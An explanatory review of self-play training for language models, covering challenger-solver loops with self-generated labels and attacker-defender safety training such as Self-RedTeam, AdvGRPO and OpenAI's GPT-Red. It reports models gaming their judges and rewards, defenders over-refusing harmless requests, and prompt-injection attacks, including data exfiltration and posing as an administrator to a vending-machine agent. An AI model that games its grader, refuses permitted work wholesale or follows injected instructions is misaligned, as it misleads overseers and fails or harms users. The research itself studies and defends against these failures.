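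The challenger's reward is (5 − *k*)/4, where *k* is the number of the solver's five answers that match the challenger's. The reward is zero if none or all of them match. Suppose the challenger misreads the bridge's opening year as 1932. Four of the solver's attempts find the correct year, 1923, and one answers 1932. The challenger then earns the maximum reward, because a single match makes the question look very hard. Under GRPO, the wrong attempt gets an advantage of +2 and each correct one gets −0.5, so the update makes the solver more likely to repeat the challenger's mistake.

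*Dr. Zero* instructs the challenger to support every answer with passages, but acknowledges that some answers will still be wrong or ambiguous. The method still works fairly well. A 3-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 32.6% on seven search benchmarks, compared with 32.7% for Search-R1, a method that trains on questions with known answers. With 7 billion parameters, the scores were 37.2% and 38.4%.

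### Majority votes

When a majority vote supplies the pseudo-labels, as in R-Zero, the mistakes come from the solver itself. Taking more votes helps less than one might expect. He, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Sci-CoE*, give a formula for the variance of an average of *M* judgements, each with error rate ε, when the correlation between any two errors is ρ:

$$\frac{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}{M}\left[1+(M-1)\rho\right]$$

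If the errors are independent, ρ is zero and the variance is inversely proportional to the number of votes. If ρ is 0.5, ten votes reduce the variance only as much as about 1.8 independent votes would, and a thousand only as much as about two. Attempts by one model at the same question are likely to have correlated errors because they come from the same weights.

More votes can even make matters worse when the model's most likely answer is wrong, because they make that answer more certain to win. *Test-Time Self-Play* (Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues, 2026) tested a form of voting for programming problems, which groups programs by their behaviour and picks the largest group. It did well when the correct programs formed the largest group and much worse when they formed the second largest. When the correct programs ranked third or lower, it couldn't find the correct solution.

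### Judges and rubrics

Essays and plans have many acceptable answers, so a loop can't grade them by comparing them with a single reference answer or taking a majority vote. *SCOPE* grades them with a rubric instead. The frozen model that serves as its admission gate also acts as judge. It reads the challenger's source document and writes criteria such as "gives the date of the strike" or "names the union that called it". It then decides which criteria the solver's response meets, and the score is the share met. The solver sees neither the document nor the rubric, so it has to find the facts by searching.

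When the researchers removed one safeguard at a time, each role learned to exploit the judge. Without the gate, the challenger wrote generic tasks and earned high rewards for them. Its reward is highest when the solver scores one half, and almost any sensible response to a task like "Discuss the causes of industrial disputes" will meet some of the criteria. Without a length penalty, the solver wrote longer and longer answers because the judge tended to score them higher, and it eventually cut back its reasoning to make room for them.

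These are the average scores of an 8-billion-parameter model on open-ended benchmarks after three iterations:

| Training | Score |
| --- | --- |
| None | 37.7 |
| Full SCOPE | 43.1 |
| Without the gate | 37.4 |
| Without the length penalty | 32.8 |

The three training runs were still close after two iterations, so a shorter experiment would have missed both failures.

The quality of the rubrics also mattered more than the quality of the marking. Varying the size of the judge that marked the answers from 4 to 32 billion parameters changed the average by only 0.7 points, but having a 4-billion-parameter model write the rubrics lowered it by 2.8 points. The small model's rubrics often left out facts from the document, so any response on the right topic could meet them.

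Another language model grades SCOPE's open-ended answers, and it may share some of the judge's preferences. Short factual questions, which SCOPE never trained on, provide better evidence. Its three models gained 7.8 to 13.8 points on these questions, so they probably learned to find and use information better.

Sci-CoE shows how the checks can become trivial. It takes questions from existing collections, so it has no challenger, but one model writes both the solutions and the checks for them. A larger fixed model applies each check to each solution. After an initial stage with known answers, a solution's reward is the share of checks it passes, and solutions that pass about 80% or more count as correct.

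A check gets a penalty for rejecting a solution that the loop treats as correct and a reward for rejecting the others. A check that passes every solution earns zero, which makes it a safe choice, but the solver learns nothing if every check does this. With only this reward, the model increasingly wrote trivial checks, such as whether the answer was in the right format.

In one example, the task is to find how many theoretical plates a distillation column needs. The reference answer is seven, but a solution gives six. A general review of the steps misses the error, but recalculating the stages one by one reveals it.

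He, Feng and colleagues added a reward for checks that differ in meaning without straying too far from the group's average. This raised the solver's average score only from 44.4% to 45.0%. Checks that look different can also share the same error.

In Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *J-Zero*, the judge trains too, since a fixed judge can't teach distinctions that it can't make. The judge learns from pairs of answers and assumes that one is better because of how the models produced it. In one kind of pair, the solver's answer counts as better than the challenger's answer to the same task, because only the solver has trained to answer. In the other, an answer assembled from the solver's work on smaller subtasks counts as better than its answer to the whole task at once. If *J* is the judge's score, training minimizes

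$$-\log \sigma\left(J(\text{better}) - J(\text{worse})\right)$$

where σ is the logistic function, which converts any number to one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the judge separates the two answers more clearly.

Chu and colleagues report that J-Zero scored an average of 4.2 points above their baselines on tasks with checkable answers and 8.0 points above on tasks without them. It kept improving through at least ten iterations, while the baselines declined after two.

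The judge's training labels can be wrong even though the judge never produces them itself. If assembled answers tend to be longer and more organized, the judge may learn to reward length and headings even when the content is wrong. J-Zero also trains the solver on the tasks where the judge's scores vary most, and those scores may vary because the judge is unreliable on those tasks.

### Auditing Dr. Zero

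A loop that records only whether two answers match can't measure how often both are wrong. In *False Frontiers*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore used an outside model to audit Dr. Zero's method. They trained Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters for three rounds, each with 18 challenger updates and 25 solver updates. At each of the 129 updates, they saved the source documents, the challenger's answers and the solver's five responses to each question.

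After training, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra built a reference answer from the evidence in each document and compared the saved answers with it, so its judgements did not affect the training.

In the first round, the challenger and solver shared a wrong answer in 0.4% of the audited pairs for the smaller model and 0.3% for the larger one. By the third round, these rates had risen to 6.1% and 8.8%, so about one match in twelve for the smaller model and one in nine for the larger was on a wrong answer. The loop still seemed to be improving because overall agreement between the two roles had also risen.

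Chen and colleagues call this "co-cheating", though they don't claim that the models coordinate deliberately. Harder questions could explain a fall in accuracy, but not why the challenger and solver increasingly made the same mistake.

### Why agreement can exceed accuracy

False agreement makes the solver look better than it is, but wrong labels can also make it look worse. If the challenger records 1932 and the solver correctly answers 1923, the solver gets no credit. Suppose an audit of 1,000 pairs finds the following:

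| Solver's response | Challenger's answer | Match? | Pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | Right | Yes | 600 |
| Wrong | The same wrong answer | Yes | 80 |
| Right | Wrong | No | 30 |
| Wrong | Different | No | 290 |

The loop records 680 matches, so agreement is 68%. The solver gave 630 right answers, so its true accuracy is 63%. The 600 pairs in which both are right count towards both figures. The 5-point difference comes from the 80 shared errors, which the loop counts as correct, minus the 30 right answers that it marked wrong.

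More generally, let *C* be the share of pairs in which both answers are right, *F* the false agreement and *L* the credit lost to wrong labels. Agreement is *A* = *C* + *F*, and the solver's true accuracy is *T* = *C* + *L*. Subtracting one from the other gives

$$A - T = F - L$$

This assumes that two right answers always match. A program that failed to recognize "NYC" and "New York City" as the same answer would lower agreement even when both answers were right.

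The audit results fit the formula. In the third round, the smaller model's agreement was 71.0% and its accuracy was 66.9%, a difference of 4.1 points. Subtracting lost credit (2.0%) from false agreement (6.1%) gives the same difference.

When the solver learns a wrong label, it replaces a right answer that the loop marked wrong with a wrong answer that the loop marks right. Agreement rises by one pair and accuracy falls by one, so the gap in the formula grows by two. Consistent with this, false agreement rose and lost credit fell in the audit.

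However, the gap between agreement and accuracy can be small even when many labels are wrong. If the 1,000 pairs had included 80 right answers marked wrong, rather than 30, the two would have been equal despite the 80 shared errors.

### Two remedies

The first remedy, multi-sample verification (MSV), checks each question before training. The model answers three times with the source document and three times without it. MSV keeps the question only if the same answer appears at least twice in each group, and that answer then replaces the challenger's. The check requires six extra answers per question, all generated by the same model whose mistakes it is meant to catch.

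The second remedy, CrossFit, changes which solver scores the challenger's questions:

1. It assigns each source document to group A or group B. Every question from a document stays in that document's group.
2. It trains one auxiliary solver only on questions from group A and another only on questions from group B.
3. In the next round, the solver trained on A scores new questions from B, and the solver trained on B scores new questions from A. These scores determine the challenger's reward, using the same formula as before.
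4. The main solver still trains on all the admitted questions from both groups.

Suppose the document about the bridge is in group A. In the original loop, the solver learns from the challenger the wrong opening year, 1932. If the challenger later asks who was mayor when the bridge opened, both may use that year and name the same wrong person. Under CrossFit, a solver trained only on group B scores this question. It has never trained on answers from the bridge document, so it is more likely to find the correct year and disagree.

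The next table shows false agreement in the third round and the main solver's average score on seven search benchmarks. It also shows computing time for the smaller model, in hours on Nvidia's H200 processors.

| Training | False agreement, 4B | False agreement, 9B | Search score, 4B | Search score, 9B | GPU-hours, 4B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | – | 38.4% | 40.9% | – |
| Dr. Zero | 6.1% | 8.8% | 40.0% | 42.8% | 379 |
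| MSV | 5.7% | 7.2% | 40.7% | 43.6% | 719 |
| CrossFit | 3.0% | 3.7% | 48.8% | 51.2% | 650 |
| MSV and CrossFit | 2.0% | 1.7% | 49.1% | 51.5% | 990 |

CrossFit's search scores were 8.8 and 8.4 points higher than Dr. Zero's, and 8.7 and 7.8 points higher than Search-R1's. The gains were larger on questions that required several facts (10.0 and 10.9 points) than on simpler ones (7.3 and 5.2). The runs with and without CrossFit were identical in the first round, and CrossFit's advantage was about 4 points after the second.

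These are large gains for a method that changes only the challenger's reward. One likely reason is that the challenger's answers became more accurate, which gave the main solver better labels to learn from. Their accuracy rose from 74.7% to 81.9% for the smaller model and from 73.7% to 85.1% for the larger. The baseline was also easy to beat, since Dr. Zero had improved the untrained models by less than 2 points.

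### Why a separate evaluator wasn't enough

A simpler explanation would be that any second solver catches mistakes that the first one misses. To test this, Chen and colleagues took 3,000 saved questions with their answers and changed only the training data of the solver that scored them:

| Scoring solver | False agreement, 4B | False agreement, 9B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main solver, as in Dr. Zero | 5.8% | 7.3% |
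| Separate, trained on all the questions | 5.8% | 6.9% |
| Separate, trained on the same sources | 6.4% | 8.7% |
| Separate, trained on a random half of the questions | 5.0% | 6.2% |
| Separate, trained on other sources | 0.4% | 0.1% |

A separate solver that learns from the same wrong labels picks up the same mistakes. If both solvers have wrongly learned that a bridge opened in 1932, having different weights doesn't help. Splitting the questions at random helps only a little, because questions about the bridge can end up in both halves. Splitting by document keeps all the questions about the bridge out of the scoring solver's training data.

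Halving the auxiliary solvers' training barely changed the result (0.5% and 0.2%), so the extra computation doesn't explain the improvement.

In the live loop, CrossFit reduced false agreement only to 3.0% and 3.7%, probably because the challenger could keep writing new questions. Solvers trained on different documents still share errors from pretraining, and two documents may repeat the same false claim. A challenger that learns to find such cases can still earn rewards for them.

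The evidence comes from two small models and only three rounds, so it's unclear whether false agreement would start rising again under CrossFit. The researchers also didn't repeat the full loop, so we don't know how much the results vary by chance. The auditor was a single model, which reached a judgement on about 86% of the pairs. The researchers report no comparison with human judgements. Because the auditor built its reference answers from the source documents, it would also miss errors in those documents.

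CrossFit took 72% more GPU time than Dr. Zero for the smaller model, and the researchers didn't test Dr. Zero with the extra time. But Dr. Zero gained only 0.4 points in its third round, so a few more rounds would probably not have closed the gap.

### What a gate can certify

These results seem to conflict with Pu and colleagues' finding that a strict admission gate was enough to keep self-play stable. MSV is also a strict gate, but false agreement was almost as high with it as without it.

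Pu and colleagues ran each program, which gave its true output regardless of what the model believed. MSV samples the model repeatedly, which shows only that its answers are consistent. If the model consistently misreads a document or remembers a false date, all six answers can contain the same error. MSV left label accuracy unchanged at 74.7% for the smaller model and raised it from 73.7% to 77.0% for the larger one.

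Test-Time Self-Play uses code execution to improve a model on a hard programming problem when no verifier is available. The challenger reads the target problem and writes related practice problems, each with a Python program that solves it. For example, one target problem is to find the largest common divisor that each number in a list can share with a certain number of others. A simpler practice problem is to find the largest integer that divides at least that many numbers in the list.

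The method then writes the practice problem's final wording and test inputs from the program, and runs the program to get the correct outputs. Running the program in Python therefore replaces a verifier, but only for the practice problems. The solver never trains on its own guesses about the target. The wording could still describe a different task from the one the program performs, although writing it from the finished program makes this less likely.

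Yoshiyama and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-8B on problems that the model solved in some but fewer than 70% of attempts. With no verifier to filter the final programs, the share of correct ones rose by 35 percentage points, mostly within the first ten training steps. Training brought almost no improvement on problems that the original model solved in 10% of attempts or fewer.

The method also requires practice tasks whose answers a program can compute. A model that does poorly at explaining the causes of a strike could write itself easier history questions, but it couldn't check its answers by running code.

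## Training an attacker and a defender against each other

*Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes how Perez and colleagues used reinforcement learning in 2022 to train one language model to attack another. A toxicity classifier supplied the attacker's reward. The target model stayed fixed, so the training improved the attacker without making the target safer.

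Developers can then train the model on the attacks that worked. *PIPETTE* (2026), a paper on prompt injection, describes this two-step procedure as common practice in industry and research. However, the procedure doesn't train the attacker on the updated model's responses. A joint loop does, with the attacker as challenger and the defender as solver. A judge, usually another language model, decides whether an attack has caused a failure.

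Impossible tasks are much less of a problem in attacker-defender training than in other self-play loops, because the defender can always respond safely by refusing (an assumption of the equilibrium theorem behind Self-RedTeam). Developers can therefore reward the attacker whenever it succeeds, without aiming for a particular solve rate. However, the defender can also avoid ever failing by refusing every request.

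### What counts as a valid failure

An attack reveals a real weakness only if the attacker used no more access than a real adversary would have and the defender's response does real harm.

Suppose an assistant searches a user's email for a delivery date. An outsider can send the user an email, but can't change the user's request or the developer's instructions. An attacker that could edit those during training would win easily, and the defender would learn to distrust the people it is supposed to obey.

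Harm is harder to define for a chatbot, because a response can sound dangerous but contain nothing useful. Bullwinkel and colleagues have GPT-4.1 judge whether a response addresses the attacker's objective, how harmful it is and how detailed it is. The attacker gets no reward for an off-topic response and some reward for an on-topic one that is either harmful or detailed, so it may get some reward for a thorough but harmless answer.

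### How the attacker can win without finding a weakness

In several of these systems, the attacker receives a "seed" request, which may be harmful or harmless, and must rewrite it without changing its intent. Unless this is enforced, the attacker can change the intent instead of improving the attack. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, the attacker's success rate stayed high, but its rewrites became much less faithful to the seeds. Self-RedTeam, their system for training both together, includes a reward for preserving intent that is meant to prevent this.

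*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) points out another way the attacker could win a zero-sum game, which is to provoke gibberish. The paper's system, AdvGame, trains the defender to answer harmless requests and to deflect harmful ones by offering safe, related information, and gibberish does neither. In AdvGame, the attacker instead wins by getting the defender to treat a harmful request as harmless, or a harmless one as harmful. An attacker's rewrite that is unfaithful to the original request always loses to a faithful one.

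Bullwinkel and colleagues found that in multi-turn conversations, their attacker often started answering the harmful request itself instead of getting the defender to answer it. They reduce the attacker's reward when its message looks like an answer.

Both sides can exploit the judge's mistakes. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the defender no reward if it responds to an English request largely in a non-Latin script, since this could fool the judge. Paulus and colleagues have their judge compare two responses directly, because they consider language models better at choosing between responses than at scoring each one. When they switched to separate scores, the attack success rate against the defender rose from 4.7% to 14.1% on HarmBench and from 8.5% to 30.8% on WildJailbreak, two standard test collections. In this section, the attack success rate is the share of harmful prompts that draw a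 harmful response, unless stated otherwise. The rewards during training had looked better with separate scores, but they weren't comparable because they came from different judges. Paulus and colleagues suspect that the models exploited the separate scores, which fits these results but isn't the only possible explanation.

Liu and colleagues checked whether Self-RedTeam's gains came from exploiting its judge, a 7-billion-parameter model called WildGuard. They trained another version with a judge from a different model family and still used WildGuard in the evaluation. This version did better than the original on 8 of 11 measures. If the gains had come from mistakes specific to WildGuard, changing the judge should have reduced them. The test can't rule out gains from exploiting mistakes that both judges make.

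### Refusing everything

A defender that sees only harmful requests can earn the maximum reward by refusing them all. Half of Self-RedTeam's seeds are therefore harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The defender gains or loses one amount depending on whether its response is harmless, and another depending on whether it was right to refuse. If both amounts are 1, three simple strategies earn the following:

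| Defender's strategy | Harmful request | Harmless request | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer everything | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| Refuse everything | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Refuse only harmful requests | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Without the harmless requests, the last two strategies would earn the same reward. Including them also rewards the attacker for finding harmless requests that the defender wrongly refuses, because the attacker gains whatever the defender loses on these two rewards. Oddly, a harmless answer to a harmful request earns the defender 0 unless it also counts as a refusal. AdvGame's judge, by contrast, would prefer a response that offers a safe alternative.

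Other systems use a judge that scores only safety. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026), which also uses one model as both attacker and defender, gives refusals and safe redirections the best safety score. This score is useful for harmful requests, but it can't by itself distinguish a careful defender from one that refuses everything.

A model can score well on a safety test made up only of harmful requests by refusing almost everything. Liu and colleagues tested a Llama model trained with LLM-LAT, a different safety method from Self-RedTeam. HarmBench's attacks succeeded against it 2.3% of the time, compared with 13.8% for a version trained with Self-RedTeam. But XSTest also includes 250 harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Linux process (stop a program). The LLM-LAT model complied with only one of them (0.4%), while the original model complied with 92.4%.

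For an agent facing prompt injections, the user's task serves as the harmless request. The email assistant could avoid every injection by refusing to open any email, but then it couldn't find the delivery date. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) therefore treats blocking an injected instruction as valuable only if the agent still completes the user's task.

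### One model in both roles

Self-RedTeam uses the same model as attacker and defender. Each role reasons privately before writing its message, and the other role sees only the message. The attacker rewrites half of the 26,000 seed prompts, and the defender sees the rest unchanged. Because the two roles have opposing rewards, their advantages are normalized separately, which Liu and colleagues found important for good results.

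Self-RedTeam uses a single model as both attacker and defender, partly to save memory and partly so that the model can find and correct its own blind spots. Paulus and colleagues object that a model that can write harmful attacks when prompted is an unsafe defender. They also warn that training for one role can interfere with the other. This happened in fewer than 10% of Self-RedTeam's Llama checkpoints, where the attacker began refusing to write attacks.

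Pure self-play also made the models worse at ordinary conversation. Qwen2.5-14B's win rate against a stronger model's answers fell from 36.9% to 21.0%. To prevent this, Liu and colleagues also trained the model to imitate its own earlier responses to ordinary requests. With this addition, the win rate was 38.1%, but HarmBench's attacks succeeded 6.4% of the time, compared with 4.6% after pure self-play and 13.1% before any training.

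Self-RedTeam also helped against attacks that adapt to the defender. One automated method that refines a single prompt succeeded 10.8% of the time against the 14-billion-parameter model, down from 21.8%. Attacks spread over several turns still succeeded 62% to 80% of the time against the three Qwen models, down from 76% to 88%. Self-RedTeam trains on single exchanges, which may explain why these attacks were much harder to stop.

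### Whether the attacker has to keep learning

These improvements could have come from safety training in general, so comparing self-play with training on fixed attacks is more informative. Each cell in the next table gives the result for fixed attacks first and self-play second. Both versions include the extra training on ordinary requests. The first four result columns give attack success rates, and the last gives the share of WildJailbreak's harmless requests that the model answered.

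| Model | WildJailbreak | WildGuardTest | HarmBench | DAN | Harmless requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65.5% / 53.9% | 30.0% / 24.5% | 19.3% / 17.8% | 32.8% / 33.0% | 98.5% / 96.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.6% / 48.9% | 20.2% / 17.9% | 15.9% / 16.1% | 21.4% / 22.2% | 99.2% / 97.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.5% / 37.2% | 12.2% / 8.0% | 8.4% / 6.4% | 10.4% / 10.6% | 98.8% / 96.9% |
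| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.9% / 21.4% | 10.2% / 9.4% | 13.7% / 14.4% | 23.0% / 23.9% | 94.1% / 93.6% |

Self-play did better for every model on WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest, but made little or no difference on DAN and gave mixed results on HarmBench. The seeds came from WildJailbreak, and WildGuardTest belongs to the same project as the judge. This suggests that the learning attacker mainly improved the defence against attacks similar to those in training. The overlap doesn't make the comparison unfair, since both versions trained with the same sources and judge. The self-play models also refused slightly more harmless requests, which may account for some of their extra safety.

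Without the extra training on ordinary requests, self-play had a clearer advantage. For the 14-billion-parameter model, DAN attacks succeeded 4.0% of the time after self-play and 12.2% of the time after training on fixed attacks. However, self-play used about 50% more training samples and took 44% to 48% longer, so some of this advantage may come from the additional training.

AdvGame provides another comparison, with separate models for the two roles. Its "fixed" attacker still rewrites seeds, but learns only to use the right format and not to succeed more often. These are the attack success rates for Qwen2.5-7B as defender:

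| Training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% |
| Against a fixed attacker | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| Against a learning attacker | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |

The defender got between 82% and 99% of its total improvement from training against a fixed attacker. Training the attacker as well halved the attack success rate on WildJailbreak, and Paulus and colleagues conclude that this training is important. But AdvGame's seeds also came from WildJailbreak, so the largest gain from a learning attacker was again on the test closest to the training data.

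AdvGame worked less well on Llama-3.1-8B. After training, the model answered 69.9% of WildJailbreak's harmless requests, down from 98.8%, although it answered slightly more of XSTest's. DAN attacks still succeeded 42.0% of the time, down from 49.3%. So a defender can become safer partly by refusing too much, even when its training data includes harmless requests.

### Giving the attacker a head start

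A learning attacker can help only if it is good enough to challenge the defender. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that if both models start from scratch, the defender soon dominates, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than finding new ones. The defender then gets nearly the same high reward on every attack, so GRPO has little training signal to use.

AdvGRPO first trains the attacker alone against a fixed target, GPT-4.1. Joint training starts with this trained attacker and an ordinary Qwen2.5-7B defender, and the two take turns learning, 10 steps at a time. The defender's training batches mix harmful and harmless objectives. The defender earns a high reward for resisting attacks on the harmful ones and for giving helpful, detailed answers to the harmless ones.

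An inexperienced attacker has a similar problem, since every attack in a group may fail and earn the same reward. AdvGRPO therefore also scores whether the attacker's messages are coherent, stay faithful to the objective and use the assigned type of attack. Bullwinkel and colleagues call the rewards "dense" because an attacker that never succeeds can still learn from these scores.

Simply adding the two scores could make the attacker care more about writing well than about succeeding. Suppose four attacks earn these scores:

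| Attack | Success score | Message score | Advantage from the sum | Sum of separate advantages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.82 | 0 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.8 | +1.15 | +2 |
| C | 0 | 0.2 | −1.15 | −2 |
| D | 0 | 0.8 | +0.82 | 0 |

If GRPO uses the sum of the scores, the update makes attack D more likely and attack A less likely, although only A had any success. This happens because the message scores vary more and so dominate the sum. AdvGRPO instead normalizes each kind of score separately before adding them, so A and D have equal totals. It then rescales the results across the whole batch.

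The preparation produced strong attackers. With up to five turns, a 14-billion-parameter attacker succeeded on 91% of HarmBench's objectives against GPT-4.1, up from 60% before training. It also succeeded on 82% to 88.5% against three models it had never trained on. Being willing to attack wasn't enough, since a Llama model that developers had modified not to refuse requests succeeded on only about 14%.

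The next table shows how joint training changed the defender. The first four columns of results give attack success rates, and the last two give the share of harmless requests that the defender didn't refuse.

| Attacker in training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | WildGuardTest | Harmless, WildJailbreak | Harmless, XSTest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 18.8% | 85.9% | 39.3% | 23.7% | 99.2% | 95.6% |
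| 7 billion parameters | 8.1% | 31.7% | 25.7% | 2.0% | 95.6% | 95.6% |
| 14 billion parameters | 4.7% | 21.2% | 24.0% | 1.7% | 88.8% | 93.6% |

The stronger attacker made the defender safer on all four tests, but also more likely to refuse harmless requests. These figures aren't directly comparable with AdvGame's, because the same untrained model scores differently in the two evaluations. On XSTest, for example, it scores 95.6% here and 82.4% in AdvGame's.

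Bullwinkel and colleagues removed one part of their method at a time and trained each version three times. Without the attacker's head start, the average success rate of HarmBench's attacks rose from 4.9% to 7.1%. On WildJailbreak it rose from 21.8% to 32.1%, but the standard deviation between runs was 16.9 points, so the size of that effect is very uncertain. The experiment supports starting with a strong attacker, but it doesn't show that the attacker needs to keep learning afterwards, because no version kept the experienced attacker frozen while the defender trained.

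### Loss of variety in attacks

An attacker trained against a fixed defender can keep repeating whatever works. If the defender is also training, it can learn to resist that type of attack, and the attacker then has less reason to repeat it. Liu and colleagues report that the attacks in Self-RedTeam, which trains both, were 17.8% more diverse in meaning than those of an attacker trained against a fixed defender.

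They also had GPT-4o sort about 250 attacks from each attacker into 35 types. If *p*<sub>i</sub> is the share of attacks of type *i*, the effective number of types is

$$N = 2^H, \qquad H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

An attacker that used four types equally often would have an *N* of 4. The attacker trained against a fixed defender had an *N* of 1.9, and its most common type made up 86.3% of its attacks. The self-play attacker had an *N* of 4.6, and its most common type made up 29.8%.

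This is a large difference, but five types still accounted for about 99% of the self-play attacks. In a separate comparison with the untrained attacker, self-play increased diversity by only about 4%. Joint training therefore seems to have preserved the model's initial variety more than it increased it.

Training the defender alongside the attacker doesn't always keep the attacks varied. AdvGRPO's attacker still settled on a narrow set of approaches. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two ways to encourage more varied wording. One helped slightly but was difficult to tune, and the other left the main strategy unchanged. As with R-Zero's repetition penalty, varied wording doesn't guarantee varied ideas. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest rewarding new strategies instead. They also think the narrow range of attacks may explain why the defender did relatively poorly on DAN.

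Other systems give the attacker more varied training. *CoER* (2026) first trains its attacker on varied examples of successful attacks, then trains each side against both past and current opponents. This should make the defender less likely to forget old defences. *GPT-Red* (2026) trains its attacker against several different defenders at once.

More varied attacks don't necessarily produce a safer defender, at least on existing tests. Liu and colleagues found that attacks varied least when the models couldn't reason before writing. Yet the 14-billion-parameter defender trained without this reasoning resisted attacks better than the full Self-RedTeam version on HarmBench, WildJailbreak, DAN and WildGuardTest, while refusing only slightly more harmless requests. Removing the reasoning did more harm to Llama-3.1-8B, which then answered only 52.8% of WildJailbreak's harmless requests, compared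 with 93.6% for the full version.

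## GPT-Red and the test of attacker-defender training at production scale

GPT-Red is an attacker that OpenAI trained mainly to find prompt injections, in the largest attacker-defender training run documented so far. OpenAI described it in a post on 15 July 2026 and in a longer paper. The run used roughly as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent GPT-5 models, though the paper does not report GPU-hours. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train the GPT-5.6 family of models, which it released the same month as the post.

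### One training round

If the defender is the email assistant looking for a delivery date, a round works as follows:

1. The system picks a task, with its conversation and files, and one of several defenders.
2. It chooses a place where an outsider could plausibly put text, such as the body of one email. It also gives the attacker a goal, such as getting the assistant to send private data to an outside address.
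3. The attacker drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, reads the result and revises the draft. It eventually submits a final version, and the system discards the trial runs.
4. Programs and language models check whether the final attack is valid. An invalid attack earns 0.
5. The system puts a valid attack into the email, and the defender continues from that point.
6. The attacker earns a reward for achieving its goal. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and still finding the delivery date.
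7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

OpenAI built most of these tasks from its existing training tasks for browsing, handling email, calling functions and writing code, so the range of attacks can grow as its models learn new kinds of work.

The attacker can change only one tool response or a few unprivileged files, and it can't edit the user's standing instructions to the assistant. It usually sees the user's latest message and the text its attack will replace. Some attacks must fit a required format or length.

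In one respect, though, GPT-Red has more access than most real attackers. After a trial, it sometimes sees everything the defender did, and it often sees the probabilities the defender gave to its words. Someone attacking a commercial product would rarely have either. The extra access probably helps GPT-Red find weaknesses, but it makes comparisons with human attackers less fair.

OpenAI assessed the validity checks by inspection and reports no error rate for them. In the simpler training tasks, where a user's message tries to override a developer's instructions, attackers often exploited badly specified rules. In one example, the instructions banned symbols, and the attacker asked for an answer in Chinese. The grader counted the Chinese characters as a violation, although the developer presumably meant symbols such as emojis. This is evaluator exploitation. OpenAI later tested GPT-5.6 on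 several test sets, one of which consists of attacks like this.

### Frozen attackers, lone attackers and single defenders

Before the main run, OpenAI compared three kinds of attacker in smaller experiments on conflicting instructions. The first was a frozen model prompted to write attacks. The second was also frozen but could test its attacks on the defender and revise them. The third learned through self-play. Defenders trained against the third improved fastest and ended up the most robust on held-out direct attacks.

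This supports training the attacker. But as with AdvGRPO, the experiment doesn't show that the attacker has to keep learning, because it didn't include an attacker that was fully trained and then frozen.

OpenAI also tried training the attacker without training the defender. These attackers did well against the defender they had trained against but worse against others, and they were more likely to repeat one type of attack. The paper mentions this result without showing the data.

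Self-play against a single defender often led to the same repetition. With several defenders, an attack that works on one may fail on another, which encourages the attacker to look for weaknesses in each. In an early run against nine defenders, attacks that worked on one didn't always work on the others. All nine were frozen, so none of them learned, and at least in this run the variety came from having many opponents.

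Another experiment tested attackers from different stages of self-play against defenders from different stages. Later attackers did better against nearly all defenders, including the later ones. This suggests that the two sides weren't just cycling through the same strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors.

### GPT-Red against human red-teamers

OpenAI's most quoted result comes from repeating a human competition. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 of those attempts succeeded. The competition had 41 scenarios, 37 of which counted towards the final results. To succeed, an attack usually had to cause a harmful action and leave no sign of it in the agent's final reply.

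OpenAI built an internal copy of the competition and set GPT-Red against GPT-5.1, one of the original 13 models. According to the *GPT-Red* post, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. OpenAI doesn't say how many scenarios the copy contained.

The 13% figure for human attackers is hard to reconcile with the original competition. Dziemian and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest share of scenarios with at least one successful attack, at 13 of 37 (35%), so people must have broken GPT-5.1 in at least 35% of the scenarios they tried on it. The 13% may be the average success rate of individual human attacks rather than the share of scenarios people broke, since the *GPT-Red* paper describes the comparison in terms of average success rates.

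The conditions also differed. The competition included GPT-5.1 only in its last wave, and the contestants divided their efforts among 13 models whose names they couldn't see, while GPT-Red could concentrate on one.

Part of GPT-Red's lead comes from being able to test its attacks on the defender first. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans when OpenAI prompted it to write attacks without testing them. It did much better when it could query the defender, and GPT-Red did better still. The gap between GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 with queries is the fairest measure of what the training added, because GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5 and both could test their attacks.

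In a similar comparison, OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 and GPT-Red the same tools and three runs each on ten data-theft tasks against a coding agent based on GPT-5.4 mini. They made similar progress on the easier tasks, but GPT-5.5 stalled after that while GPT-Red kept finding successful attacks. This is decent evidence that the training taught GPT-Red something prompting alone didn't bring out, at least on a small set of tasks.

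### The vending machine

OpenAI also tested GPT-Red on an AI agent that was running a vending machine in its office. The agent, built by Andon Labs, talked to customers, set prices and ordered stock. GPT-Red had three goals: to cut the price of an expensive item to the minimum of $0.50, to get the agent to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order. It achieved all three, in part by posing as a trusted administrator.

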